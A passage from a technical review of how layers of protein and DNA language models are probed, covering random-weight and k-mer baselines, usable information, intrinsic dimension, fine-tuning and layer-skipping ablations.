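| Secondary structure (one of three test sets) | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Location in the cell | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Melting temperature | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.27 | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| AAV, from one or two mutations to more | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| GB1, from weak variants to strong ones | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
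| GB1, random split | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| AAV, from single mutations to more | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GB1, from one or two mutations to more | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.27 | 0.44 |

Only secondary structure prediction passed the depth test, and it passed on all three test sets. Performance on it also improved with model size and further training. Li and colleagues conclude that it is their only task well aligned with pretraining.

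Pretraining clearly helped on the next five tasks in the table, but scores did not rise consistently with depth. The largest gains came in the first three to five layers, and scores generally levelled off after that, even in models with more than 30 layers. Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks may rely on low-level features the model learns early in pretraining.

"Early" can mean in the first few layers of the network or after relatively little training. Li and colleagues tested whether features were learned early in training by using saved checkpoints of CARP, the earliest from one-eighth of the way through. Later checkpoints did not reliably predict these five tasks better, although location in the cell, at 0.83, came fairly close to the 0.9 threshold. The test cannot show what the model had learned before the earliest checkpoint.

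For the last two tasks, GB1 and AAV, Li and colleagues found no benefit from pretraining. On GB1, a one-hot encoding matched ESM-1b. On AAV, ESM-1b beat the one-hot encoding but did not significantly beat its random copies. However, the two largest CARP models did beat their random and shuffled copies on AAV by the study's own significance test, so the lack of benefit on that task is better supported for ESM than for CARP.

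The controls vary in strength. On melting temperature, the random copy reached 0.32, while the one-hot encoding reached only 0.12. This is probably because a one-hot encoding relies on positions, which do not correspond across unrelated proteins, while a random network's averaged vectors still reflect amino-acid composition. Beating a one-hot encoding on such a task is therefore weak evidence of learning.

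Larger pretrained models did better on location, melting temperature and one of the AAV tasks. Li and colleagues attribute part of this to the number of parameters, because larger random copies also did better on two of these tasks. Microsoft later summarised the finding by saying that bigger models sometimes capture useful information by chance. The effect of size alone is small in the published scores. When ESM-1 grew from 43 million to 670 million parameters, its melting temperature score rose from 0.48 to 0.58 with pretraining and from 0.36 to 0.38 without it.

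### What the depth test can miss

The threshold of 0.9 is arbitrary, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A rank correlation also ignores how much a score changes, so a profile that gains 0.0001 at every layer has a correlation of 1. If scores instead rise at each of the first 32 layers of a 33-layer model and then fall at the last one to below the first, the correlation is about 0.82. The task then fails the test even though the deep layers before the last are the best. Failing the test therefore does not show that a task needs only the first few layers. The levelling off after three to five layers is better evidence of that.

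This may also explain an apparent conflict over melting temperature. Joeres and colleagues found that the last layer usually predicted it best, but Li and colleagues found that scores tended to fall with depth in ESM-1b. Both findings can be true if scores start fairly high, drop, and recover only near the end.

Li and colleagues' tables of control scores cover only the last layer. They show that pretraining improved that layer's features for most tasks, but not how much of the rise in scores over the early layers would also occur in a copy of the model with random weights. Measuring that would require subtracting the copy's score from the trained model's score at each layer.

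### Random copies of DNA models

In genomics, randomly initialised models have come close to pretrained ones on some tasks. *Tokenization to Transfer*, a 2026 conference paper, compared seven models with randomly initialised copies on 52 tasks, and the copies were strong baselines. The gain from pretraining depended on how the model split DNA into tokens, and seemed larger for models that read groups of nucleotides than for those that read single nucleotides. Models that read single nucleotides often matched or beat larger pretrained models that read groups.

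The paper's earlier version had a stronger title, *Genomic Foundationless Models: Pretraining Does Not Promise Performance*. The later abstract reports modest improvements from pretraining over strong random baselines.

According to an automated summary by Paper Notes, pretraining raised Matthews correlation on histone tasks by 0.014 for Caduceus and 0.031 for HyenaDNA, both of which read single nucleotides. The gains were 0.111 for a 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer and 0.177 for a newer, smaller version, both of which read six nucleotides at a time. But a 580-million-parameter model that reads single nucleotides gained 0.148, so token length does not fully determine the gain.

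These scores come from fine-tuning both versions on each task, so they show whether pretraining is a useful starting point for further training, not what a frozen layer contains. In a separate test of frozen features, five of the seven random models outperformed their pretrained counterparts, but only after the researchers increased the size of the random models' embeddings. Larger embeddings give a classifier more features to use, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

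A high score at the first layer of a DNA model may reflect how the model splits the sequence into tokens. A model that reads six nucleotides at a time starts with a learned vector for each 6-mer, and averaging those vectors gives a weighted summary of 6-mer composition. A model that reads single nucleotides needs at least one layer to combine neighbours. If the two models peak at different depths, the difference in tokens could be part of the reason.

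### What embeddings add to k-mer counts

Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, compared the last layers of five models with 6-mer counts on 57 datasets. They first used each set of features separately. They then combined the counts with the embeddings and measured the change in Matthews correlation:

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = \text{score}(\text{6-mers and embedding}) - \text{score}(\text{6-mers alone})$$

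Both comparisons used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | Datasets where 6-mers alone beat the embedding | Mean change from adding the embedding | Datasets that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTv3, 650 million | 13 of 57 | +0.072 | 46 of 57 |
| Caduceus | 26 of 57 | +0.022 | 35 of 57 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 of 57 | −0.016 | 18 of 57 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 of 57 | −0.034 | 18 of 57 |
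| Evo 2, 1 billion | 52 of 57 | −0.075 | 8 of 57 |

NTv3, a recent Nucleotide Transformer, had its most consistent advantage on splice sites, where it beat the best k-mer baseline on every dataset. It also did so on 83% of the promoter datasets, so composition does not fully explain high scores on promoters.

The classifier still had all the 6-mer counts after the embeddings were added, so the negative changes do not mean that information was lost. Random forests consider a random subset of features at each split, so adding hundreds of unhelpful features can make them consider better ones less often. The embeddings did not help this classifier, but another one might make better use of them.

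The result for Evo 2 may also depend on the layer. Its developers recommend intermediate layers, but Civale, Bagdanov and Magi used the final layer of the 1-billion-parameter version and did not systematically test earlier ones. An intermediate layer might do better, though not necessarily better than 6-mer counts.

They also shuffled each sequence without changing its 6-mer counts, so any drop in score must come from changes in longer-range order. With the probe left unchanged, NTv3's average score fell by 0.143, HyenaDNA's by 0.063 and DNABERT-2's by 0.024. After they retrained the probe on shuffled sequences, the drops were about half as large. HyenaDNA's embeddings therefore contain some useful information about order, even though adding them to 6-mer counts did not improve the average score.

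### Composition and position in promoters

A model's own predictions, made without a probe, can also rely on composition. In *The Mechanistic Invariance Test*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) tested this with 650 promoter sequences based on the bacterium *E. coli*. The copying machinery recognises two short motifs in these promoters, the −35 box and the −10 box. When a mutation weakens the −10 box, other elements can compensate, including the UP element, a stretch rich in A and T that works only upstream of the −35 box.

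Cheng and Zhang scored sequences by the probabilities that five DNA models assigned to them. They compared weakened promoters with compensated ones, and correctly placed elements with the same nucleotides in a scrambled arrangement. HyenaDNA assigned a higher probability to the compensated promoter in 63% of pairs, but to the correct arrangement in only 48%. For the other models, the second figure ranged from 40% to 52%, where 50% is chance.

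To find out what the models responded to instead, they varied the proportion of A and T in the surrounding sequence from 30% to 80%. In the three models they tested, scores rose with AT content (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). HyenaDNA's score rose by about 21 units over this range, whereas moving the UP element to a wrong position lowered it by only 0.46.

Cheng and Zhang also report that Evo 2 and Caduceus scored the wrong position higher than the correct one, by 0.55 and 0.75 units respectively. These differences are probably too small to show that the models preferred the wrong position, though the results do support the conclusion that they had no clear preference for the correct one. HyenaDNA's scores at each position had a standard deviation of about 4 across 30 sequences. If the other two models' scores vary by a similar amount, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.

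The test may also be unfair to most of these models. HyenaDNA, Caduceus and the tested version of the Nucleotide Transformer were trained on human DNA, and human promoters do not use the −35 and −10 boxes. Cheng and Zhang describe GROVER as trained on bacteria, but the title of the paper they cite for it says that it learned from the human genome. Evo 2 did train on bacterial DNA, so its failure is the most informative, though the test used only its 1-billion-parameter version.

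A simple scoring rule with about 100 parameters scored the correct arrangement higher in 98% of pairs. A version that used only the order and spacing of the elements, not fixed positions, did so in 92%. This shows that the sequences contain enough information to solve the task. But Cheng and Zhang wrote the biological rules into both versions, so the results don't show that a small model would learn those rules from DNA.

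A probe can easily read AT content from averaged vectors, even before the first layer. A probe that has to distinguish AT-rich promoters from other DNA may score well at every depth for this reason alone. Comparing promoters with other sequences of the same composition would better test what the layers learned.

### When a baseline matches the peak

Suppose a 33-layer model's profile peaks in the middle, and a random copy almost matches it there. The scores in this example are invented.

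| | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random copy | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Layer 16 gives the best predictions, so it is the right choice for someone who only needs features. But pretraining makes the largest difference at layer 33. The peak at layer 16 mostly reflects the input and the architecture, so it is poor evidence that the model learned the relevant biology in its middle layers.

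If a one-hot encoding or k-mer counts score as well as an early peak layer, the early layers may simply preserve useful parts of the input, such as composition or the identity of a mutated residue. If later layers make this information harder to extract, training may have caused the decline after the peak, even if it contributed little to the peak itself. The early plateaus that Bikias and colleagues found on AAV and GB1 could be an example, since one-hot features did slightly better there.

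A layer may have learned something even if an untrained network matches its score. ELMo's second layer was about as accurate as an untrained network, but its probe relied less on word identity. The task may also be too easy to reveal a difference. On GB1, ESM-1b scored 0.09 higher than a copy with random weights when Li and colleagues split the variants at random, and 0.17 higher when they trained on weak variants and tested on strong ones. But a harder test doesn't always widen the lead, which disappeared when the linear model was trained on about 400 variants with one or two mutations and tested on variants with three or four.

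Subtracting one score from another is also only a rough guide, because two sets of features can reach the same score with different information. The test used by Civale, Bagdanov and Magi combines the embeddings with the simple features, which addresses this problem more directly. Repeating it at every layer would show which layer's embeddings improve most on composition, and that could be a different layer from the one that scores highest on its own.

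## Why would the last layer be worse than an earlier one?

A probe's score can fall over the last layers even when the information is still there, because it may be in a form that a simple probe cannot read. Researchers have proposed several causes for the drop. Late layers may become specialized for the pretraining objective and less useful for other tasks, masked models may reconstruct their input near the output, the vectors may become badly arranged for a probe, or the proteins may differ too much from the pretraining data. There is good evidence that the pretraining objective matters, but the objective does not explain why some whole-protein tasks peak early and others late.

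### Total and usable information

By the data processing inequality, the complete set of token vectors at a later layer cannot contain more information about the property a probe predicts than the complete set at an earlier layer. If a probe with access to all the token vectors scores higher at the later layer, the information must have become easier for the probe to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this distinction into a measurable quantity. An encrypted message contains as much information as the decrypted text, but a reader without the key can do nothing with it. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

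$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H)$$

The last term is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach given the vectors $H$, and the term before it is the lowest average loss without them. Computation such as decryption can raise this usable information, even though it cannot raise the total information. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the same idea to datasets, where it explains why a predictor learns more easily from embeddings than from counts of short word sequences.

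In one class of models, the total information about the input does not fall either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers trained to predict the next token almost surely give different vectors to different inputs. Their proof treats the distance between two inputs' vectors as a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. For any two inputs, they found weights that give different vectors, which rules out the first case. They then showed that ordinary training does not move a model into the small set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models without finding two inputs that shared a vector.

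In such a model, the vectors at every layer identify the input sequence, so they retain all the information the sequence contains about $Y$. This should apply to ProGen2 and ProtGPT2, but the proof doesn't cover masked models such as ESM-2. The proof also counts two vectors as different however slightly they differ, and a real probe may be unable to use a tiny difference.

The inequality does not apply to the averaged vectors used in most protein profiles, which can gain information with depth. A single token's vector can also gain information by drawing on other tokens.

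### A signal that appears and then disappears

A probe's score can rise and fall while the total information stays the same. Suppose a protein fails to fold if it has exactly one of two mutations, A or B, but folds if it has both, because they compensate for each other. It also folds if it has neither. Let $a$ be 1 if A is present and 0 otherwise, define $b$ the same way for B, and assume all four combinations are equally common.

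After layer 1, the vector for each variant contains $a$ and $b$. A linear probe computes a score $w_a a + w_b b + c$ and predicts failure if the score is positive. To get the two single mutants right, it needs

$$w_a + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_b + c > 0$$

so $w_a + w_b + 2c$ must be positive. To get the original protein and the double mutant right, it needs

$$c < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad w_a + w_b + c < 0$$

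so the same sum must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions, and the probe gets at most three of the four variants right.

Layer 2 then adds a third number, $m = \max(0, a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both mutations are present. The feed-forward part of a transformer can compute functions of this kind. A linear probe now succeeds, because $a + b - 2m$ is 1 for the variants that fail to fold and 0 for the others. If the model does not use $m$ to compute its output, layer 3 may subtract it to free space for other information, and the linear probe then fails as it did at layer 1.

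| Layer | Contents of the vector | Total information about folding | Usable by a linear probe | Nearest-neighbour probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$, $b$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | correct |
| 2 | $a$, $b$, $m$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | correct |
| 3 | $a$, $b$ | 1 bit | 0 bits | correct |

The nearest-neighbour probe succeeds at every layer if the training set contains enough copies of each variant, because it only has to find an identical copy.

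Now suppose that layer 3 erases $b$ as well as $m$. Because $a$ alone gives no information about whether the protein folds, the total information falls to zero and every probe fails, yet the linear profile is the same as before. We therefore can't tell from a drop in a linear probe's score whether the information is gone or has become harder to read. A more flexible probe can help distinguish the two cases.

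### When the fit itself fails

A linear probe can also fail at a layer where a good linear rule exists. If $X$ is the matrix of training vectors, with one protein per row, and $y$ holds the measured values, ordinary linear regression sets the weights to

$$w = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

In some directions the vectors may hardly vary. The matrix $X^{\top}X$ then has a very small eigenvalue there, and inverting it magnifies noise. An eigenvalue of 0.001, for instance, multiplies whatever lies in that direction by 1,000. Ridge regression adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before inverting:

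$$w = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the multiplier in the same direction drops to about 1. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* calls this correction essential for comparing layers, because embeddings often vary mainly along a few directions, and the extent of this differs between layers.

This may be why the linear fits failed in the two models whose last layers gave negative correlations for the stability of a set of proteins, most of them designed. Repeating those fits with a ridge penalty would test this.

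### A mismatch with the pretraining task

In the mutation example, layer 3 removed a useful feature because the model's output did not depend on it. Joeres and colleagues explain the decline in protein models in much the same way. They propose that pretraining improves each layer for predicting amino acids, while a downstream task may require different information. They tested this in three experiments.

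The first experiment measured how well each layer serves the pretraining task. Linear probes trained at every layer of the ESM-2 models predicted hidden residues in 10,000 proteins, with 15% of the residues hidden. For the ProGen2 models, the probes predicted the next residue after a random cut in each protein. In both families the loss fell almost steadily with depth, so performance on the pretraining task was still improving in the late layers that do worse on many downstream tasks.

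In the second experiment, they fine-tuned all the weights of ESM-2 150M separately for each of six whole-protein tasks, then probed the layers again. The scores now generally rose all the way to the last layer. In the third experiment, the six fine-tuned models did worse than the original on the hidden-residue test.

Joeres and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between the two tasks causes the decline in the original model. Their experiments are consistent with this, and they show that training on a task can make the last layer the best one for that task. But they are weaker evidence about what caused the original decline, because fine-tuning attaches a predictor to the last layer and adjusts the network until that predictor works. This would probably improve the last layer whatever had made it worse.

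The steady improvement on residue-level tasks also has two possible explanations. Predicting secondary structure resembles pretraining more than predicting solubility does, and it requires no averaging. To separate the two, we could average the vectors and predict the fraction of each protein that forms helices. If the last layer still did best, similarity to pretraining would be the better explanation. If an earlier layer did better, averaging would probably be part of the reason.

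Research on images provides a cleaner test. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained a network on computer-generated scenes to predict how an object was rotated. A linear probe predicted the rotation best from the last layer, but predicted other properties, such as the lamp's position, best from three to five layers earlier. This could still reflect a difference in difficulty, since lamp position may need less processing than rotation.

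Another of their experiments largely rules that out. They trained a network with a small extra stack of layers at the end, called a head, on 250 randomly chosen categories of photographs, then probed it on those categories and on other random sets of 250. The best features for the training categories came from the head, while those for every other set came from the layer just before it. Because the sets were random, they should have been about equally difficult, so the difference must come from what the network had learned to predict. The result may not carry over fully to protein models, since these were image classifiers trained with labels.

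A mismatch between tasks also helps explain why both the early layers and the last layer seem useful for predicting the effects of mutations. Probes predict GFP brightness best from early layers, but zero-shot scoring rates mutations using probabilities from the last layer. Joeres and colleagues point out that zero-shot scoring uses the pretraining task itself, while a probe learns from labelled examples.

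### What fine-tuning changes

*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* reports a broader study of layers in fine-tuned models. The study covers seven model families and six datasets, including ones for GFP brightness, solubility and secondary structure. It compares full fine-tuning with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen original weights in 4 bits.

Nearest-neighbour scores, averaged over the six datasets, generally rose with depth after both kinds of fine-tuning, though less strongly with QLoRA. This agrees with what Joeres and colleagues found in ESM-2 150M. But the study reports broadly the same rise in the original models before fine-tuning, and suggests that fine-tuning amplifies an existing pattern.

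That may be compatible with the late declines in other studies, because an average over six datasets can rise even when the scores for one of them fall. Joeres and colleagues, for example, found that the nearest-neighbour score for GFP brightness in ESM-2 650M dropped from 0.722 at the best layer to 0.626 at the last. The six-dataset average also includes secondary structure, on which late layers tend to do better, although here the probe only had to predict the most common structure in each protein. Showing that fine-tuning removes a decline requires comparing the layer profiles before and after fine-tuning for each task separately.

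The study also measured where fine-tuning changes a model, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For matrices $A$ and $B$ that hold the centred token vectors of two models at the same layer,

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert B^{\top}A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A \rVert_F \, \lVert B^{\top}B \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. In nearly all models, the first layers stayed very similar to the original under both methods, and larger differences appeared in the middle and late layers.

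This fits the idea that late layers are specialised for pretraining and need the most revision. However, the residual stream carries every change forward, so differences would tend to accumulate with depth even if fine-tuning altered each layer's update by the same amount. Comparing individual layers' updates would better show where fine-tuning acts.

### Rebuilding the input

A mismatch between tasks doesn't explain what the last layers do to the features. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) give a more specific account for masked models, based on text. They trained 6-layer transformers on translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction. The models had the same architecture, data and starting weights, so any differences between them came from the objective.

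They then measured how much information each token's vector contains about the word it started from. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, grouped the vectors into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and word. The mutual information fell steadily with depth in the next-word model, while in the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

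Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction. Other measurements fit this description. In the masked model, the influence of neighbouring words on which vectors lay close together peaked at layer 2 and then declined. The influence of a word's grammatical category also declined in the upper layers.

They also replaced some tokens with random words and had the model recover the originals. Information about the random word fell with depth, while information about the original rose. The top layers therefore represent the model's prediction rather than simply copying the input.

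A user who extracts protein embeddings normally masks nothing, so the amino acid predicted at each position is usually the one in the input. If ESM-2 behaves like the text model, its last layers restore information from the starting vectors. Averaging last-layer vectors across the sequence would then give something closer to amino-acid composition, and differences in fold or family would account for less of the variation. This would also fit the late-layer recovery of nearest-neighbour scores for melting temperature and species, which are both related to composition.

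The evidence for proteins is indirect, though. The text model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, while a protein model predicts one of about 20 amino acids, so identifying a token may take up much less of the protein model's vector. Reconstructing the input also can't explain why the last layer is worse in next-token models. In ProGen2 Small, the nearest-neighbour score for fold fell from 0.673 at the best layer to 0.445 at the last. The last layer of that model has to represent the next residue, which could displace other features in a similar way.

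### The shape of the data at each layer

The arrangement of the vectors might also show which layers are useful. Each pooled ESM-2 650M embedding has 1,280 numbers, but the embeddings of a set of proteins may vary in only a few independent ways. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe that variation.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated it from the distances between each protein and its two nearest neighbours:

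1. For each protein $i$, they measured the distance $r_{i,1}$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_{i,2}$ to its second nearest.
2. They calculated the ratio $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$.
3. They found the dimension $d$ that best fits the distribution of these ratios.

If the points are about equally dense within each small neighbourhood, the share of ratios below any value $\mu$ is

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}$$

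The median ratio is then $2^{1/d}$. Along a line ($d = 1$), the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 6 dimensions it is only about 12% farther, and in 25 dimensions about 3%.

They also measured neighbourhood overlap, the share of nearest neighbours that a protein keeps from one layer to another. If $N_k^{l}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of protein $i$ at layer $l$, the overlap between layers $l$ and $m$ for $n$ proteins is

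$$\chi_k^{l,m} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N_k^{l}(i) \cap N_k^{m}(i) \right|$$

A value of 0.9 with $k = 10$ means that nine of the ten neighbours stay the same on average.

In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension rose quickly over roughly the first third of the network, to about 20 in the 35-million-parameter version, 25 in the 650-million version and 32 in the 3-billion version. It then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers, before rising near the end towards the value for the starting vectors. Neighbours changed most during the first rise, when consecutive layers shared only about half of them. On the plateau, consecutive layers shared more than 90% in the larger models.

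Valeriani and colleagues compare this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. ESM-2 650M learns this compression during training. Across saved versions of the model, the dimension of the plateau layers dropped substantially between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, while that of the last layers rose.

The plateau also had the best features for finding distant relatives. Valeriani and colleagues counted how many of a protein's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same superfamily, excluding close relatives from the same family. The share was about 0.8 on the plateau and 0.4 at the last layer. Joeres and colleagues report a similar drop in nearest-neighbour scores for superfamily, from 0.893 to 0.605 in ESM-2 650M. The practical benefit can be smaller. In a ProtT5 search that used only the closest protein, moving to a plateau layer improved accuracy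 by about 6%.

Valeriani and colleagues propose finding the best layer without labels by looking for where the intrinsic dimension is lowest, much as Skean and colleagues proposed with their measures for text. In ESM-2, however, the intrinsic dimension stays near its minimum across more than half of the network, so this method can at best rule out the early layers and the very last ones.

Joeres and colleagues tested the idea on many more tasks. They calculated intrinsic dimension, neighbourhood overlap, and the share of variation along the ten main directions. The overlap was again high except in the first and last layers. But the measures did not predict which layer would work best for a task, and Joeres and colleagues conclude that users have to find it by testing.

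The mutation example shows that such measures can fail because they don't use the labels. If we asked whether mutation A is present instead of whether the protein folds, the layer 1 vectors would have the same shape, but a linear probe would now succeed. Intrinsic dimension may work well for superfamilies because relatedness is one of the main ways natural proteins differ, so compressing the data tends to bring relatives together. The GFP mutants all belong to one family, so such compression need not separate bright mutants from dim ones.

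### Proteins unlike the pretraining data

Late layers might also work less well on proteins unlike those the model saw in pretraining. Joeres and colleagues first tested this with the pretraining task, using 11,444 proteins from environmental samples that were less than 30% identical to any sequence in UniProt, the main public protein database. In early layers, the loss was about the same for these proteins as for known ones, but in deeper layers it fell much less than it did for known proteins. The deeper layers therefore improved amino-acid prediction mainly for familiar proteins.

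This does not show whether late layers also become less useful for downstream tasks. To test that, Joeres and colleagues used two sets of enzymes, each with natural and computer-designed members. Both sets were about 70% identical to their closest match in UniProt. Probes could not predict the activity of designed lysozymes from any layer, but they predicted the activity of designed chorismate mutases about as well as that of natural ones. The lysozyme set has only 190 proteins, compared with 2,748 chorismate mutases, so a lack of training data could explain the difference.

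Joeres and colleagues also split the dataset of mainly designed miniproteins into three parts and trained separate probes on each. The probes predicted stability about as well for mutants of designed proteins as for mutants of natural proteins in the larger stability dataset, but did worse for designed proteins without sets of close variants. They conclude that having enough similar sequences in the probe's training data matters more than having them in the pretraining data.

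This is compatible with the shift towards earlier layers that Odonnat and colleagues found with corrupted photographs, because they tested the probe on data unlike the data it was trained on. Joeres and colleagues mainly varied how similar the proteins were to the model's pretraining data. A protein experiment closer to the one on images would train a probe at every layer on some protein families and test it on increasingly distant ones.

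### Why whole-protein tasks differ

Joeres and colleagues regard the differences among whole-protein tasks as the main open question, since a mismatch with pretraining does not explain them.

Their results suggest that the proteins in a dataset matter more than the property being predicted. Two tasks on the same proteins usually had similar profiles, but the three stability datasets had different ones. For example, early layers did best on average for the mainly designed proteins, while the last layer usually did best for melting temperature. The comparison is imperfect because the three datasets measure stability in different ways and the paired tasks were closely related.

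One possible explanation is that deeper layers group proteins by family and make differences between close variants less prominent. This would make folds easier to recognise but, as the GFP results suggest, mutants of one protein harder to compare. However, linear probes on GB1 variants lost little performance at the last layer, while nearest-neighbour probes lost more. Perhaps the differences remain but make up a smaller share of the variation in the representations.

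A better test would measure several unrelated properties, such as solubility, melting temperature and location in the cell, on the same set of proteins. If their layer-wise profiles still agreed, the cause would be the proteins and how the model arranges them, but if they peaked at different depths, the cause would be the properties themselves.

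## What happens when a layer is skipped or removed?

Researchers skip or delete a layer to test whether a network depends on it, which probing cannot show. The result of this method, called ablation, depends on what they measure. A layer may affect the computations of later layers, the model's prediction at the same position, its predictions at other positions, or its performance on a new task after further training, and it can matter for one of these but not the others.

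Skipping a late layer often changes a large text model little, and Siji and colleagues found something similar in protein models. However, their main experiment does not measure the effect a late layer is most likely to have.

### Late layers in text models

Skipping a layer is simple in a network that adds updates to a running sum. Write $u_j^{l} = h_j^{l} - h_j^{l-1}$ for the update that layer $l$ makes to token $j$. To skip layer $s$, the researcher leaves out its update, passes the vector on unchanged, and lets all later layers run on the altered input. If $\tilde{u}_j^{l}$ is the update that a later layer makes in this second run, the relative change in its computation is

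$$\frac{\lVert u_j^{l} - \tilde{u}_j^{l} \rVert}{\lVert u_j^{l} \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means layer $l$ computed the same update without layer $s$, and a value of 1 means the change was as large as the update itself.

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems and recorded the largest change across all tokens and problems. Late layers mattered for the current token's prediction but had little influence on later layers. They then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a random point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Apart from a few layers near the top, skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed almost nothing for those later tokens. They conclude that the first half gathers information that other tokens can reuse, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

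The direction of the updates fits this account. Through much of the first half of the layers, the updates mostly pointed against the existing vector, which removes information from it. Around the middle, at the same depth where the updates became smaller, they began to point the same way as the vector, which strengthens what is already there.

In two studies, language models did not use more layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues compared maths problems of different difficulty, and questions that required different numbers of facts, and found that the most influential layers stayed at the same depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also finds no effect of difficulty, and reports that the share of layers a model effectively uses stays roughly constant as models grow.

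### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) named the finding that deep layers contribute much less than early ones. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without further training, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually made little difference. But in BERT-Large, which they tested on reading comprehension, removing a deep layer did much more harm than removing an early one.

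Sun and colleagues attribute this to where the network normalises its vectors. Most recent text models use pre-layer normalisation (Pre-LN), in which each part of a layer rescales its input to a standard size and adds its output to the unscaled stream. BERT uses post-layer normalisation (Post-LN), which rescales the stream after each addition.

Under Pre-LN, the stream can keep growing. In a simplified example where every layer adds an independent update with variance 1, the stream's variance after $l$ layers is about $l$. The next update is then about $1/\sqrt{l}$ as large as the stream, which is 50% after 4 layers, 20% after 25 and 11% after 80.

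A larger stream also makes a layer less sensitive to its input. If the stream's standard deviation is $\sigma$, normalisation divides by $\sigma$, so any change in the stream is $\sigma$ times smaller by the time it enters the layer's computation. Writing $f$ for the attention or feed-forward part, the derivative of its output is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[x + f(\text{LN}(x))\right] = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \text{LN}(x)} \frac{\partial \text{LN}(x)}{\partial x}$$

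The last factor shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. When the whole second term is close to zero, changes in the layer's input reach its output almost unaltered. Sun and colleagues prove only that the growth in variance is between linear and exponential, though they describe it as exponential, so the theory alone doesn't determine how strong the effect is.

Their most convincing evidence comes from two 130-million-parameter models that they trained from scratch and that differed only in normalisation. In the Post-LN model, early layers were easy to remove but deep ones were not. In the Pre-LN model, most layers after the first were easy to remove.

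Their remedy multiplies the normalised input at layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$ to limit the growth of the stream. It improved pretraining in models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, but *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not increase the use of late layers by any of three measures. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their late layers more.

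A multiple-choice exam can also fail to show what a layer contributes. Only the highest-ranked answer counts, so a model's probabilities can shift considerably without changing its score. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but harmed its performance in maths.

### Skipping a layer in a protein model

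Siji and colleagues applied these methods to 26 versions of seven protein model families: ESM-2, ProGen2 and five newer ones. Profluent-E1 is a masked model that can also take related proteins as input. DPLM is a diffusion model that restores a corrupted sequence in several steps, and DPLM2 extends it to three-dimensional structure. ESM3 was trained on masked sequences, structures and descriptions of function. ProGen3 predicts the next token with a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only part of the network's parameters.

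For ProGen2 and ProGen3, they skipped a layer up to a random position and measured the effect on later positions, as Csordás and colleagues had done. The other models have no "later" positions in this sense, because every residue can draw on every other one. Applied to GFP, the adapted procedure would be:

1. Mask 15% of the residues, about 36 of 238, and run the model normally.
2. Choose 20% to 80% of the masked positions at random, and 20% to 80% of the visible ones.
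3. Run the model again, skipping one layer at the chosen positions only.
4. Compare the two runs at every later layer, using only the masked positions that were not chosen.

They did this four times for each of 40 proteins and kept the largest change.

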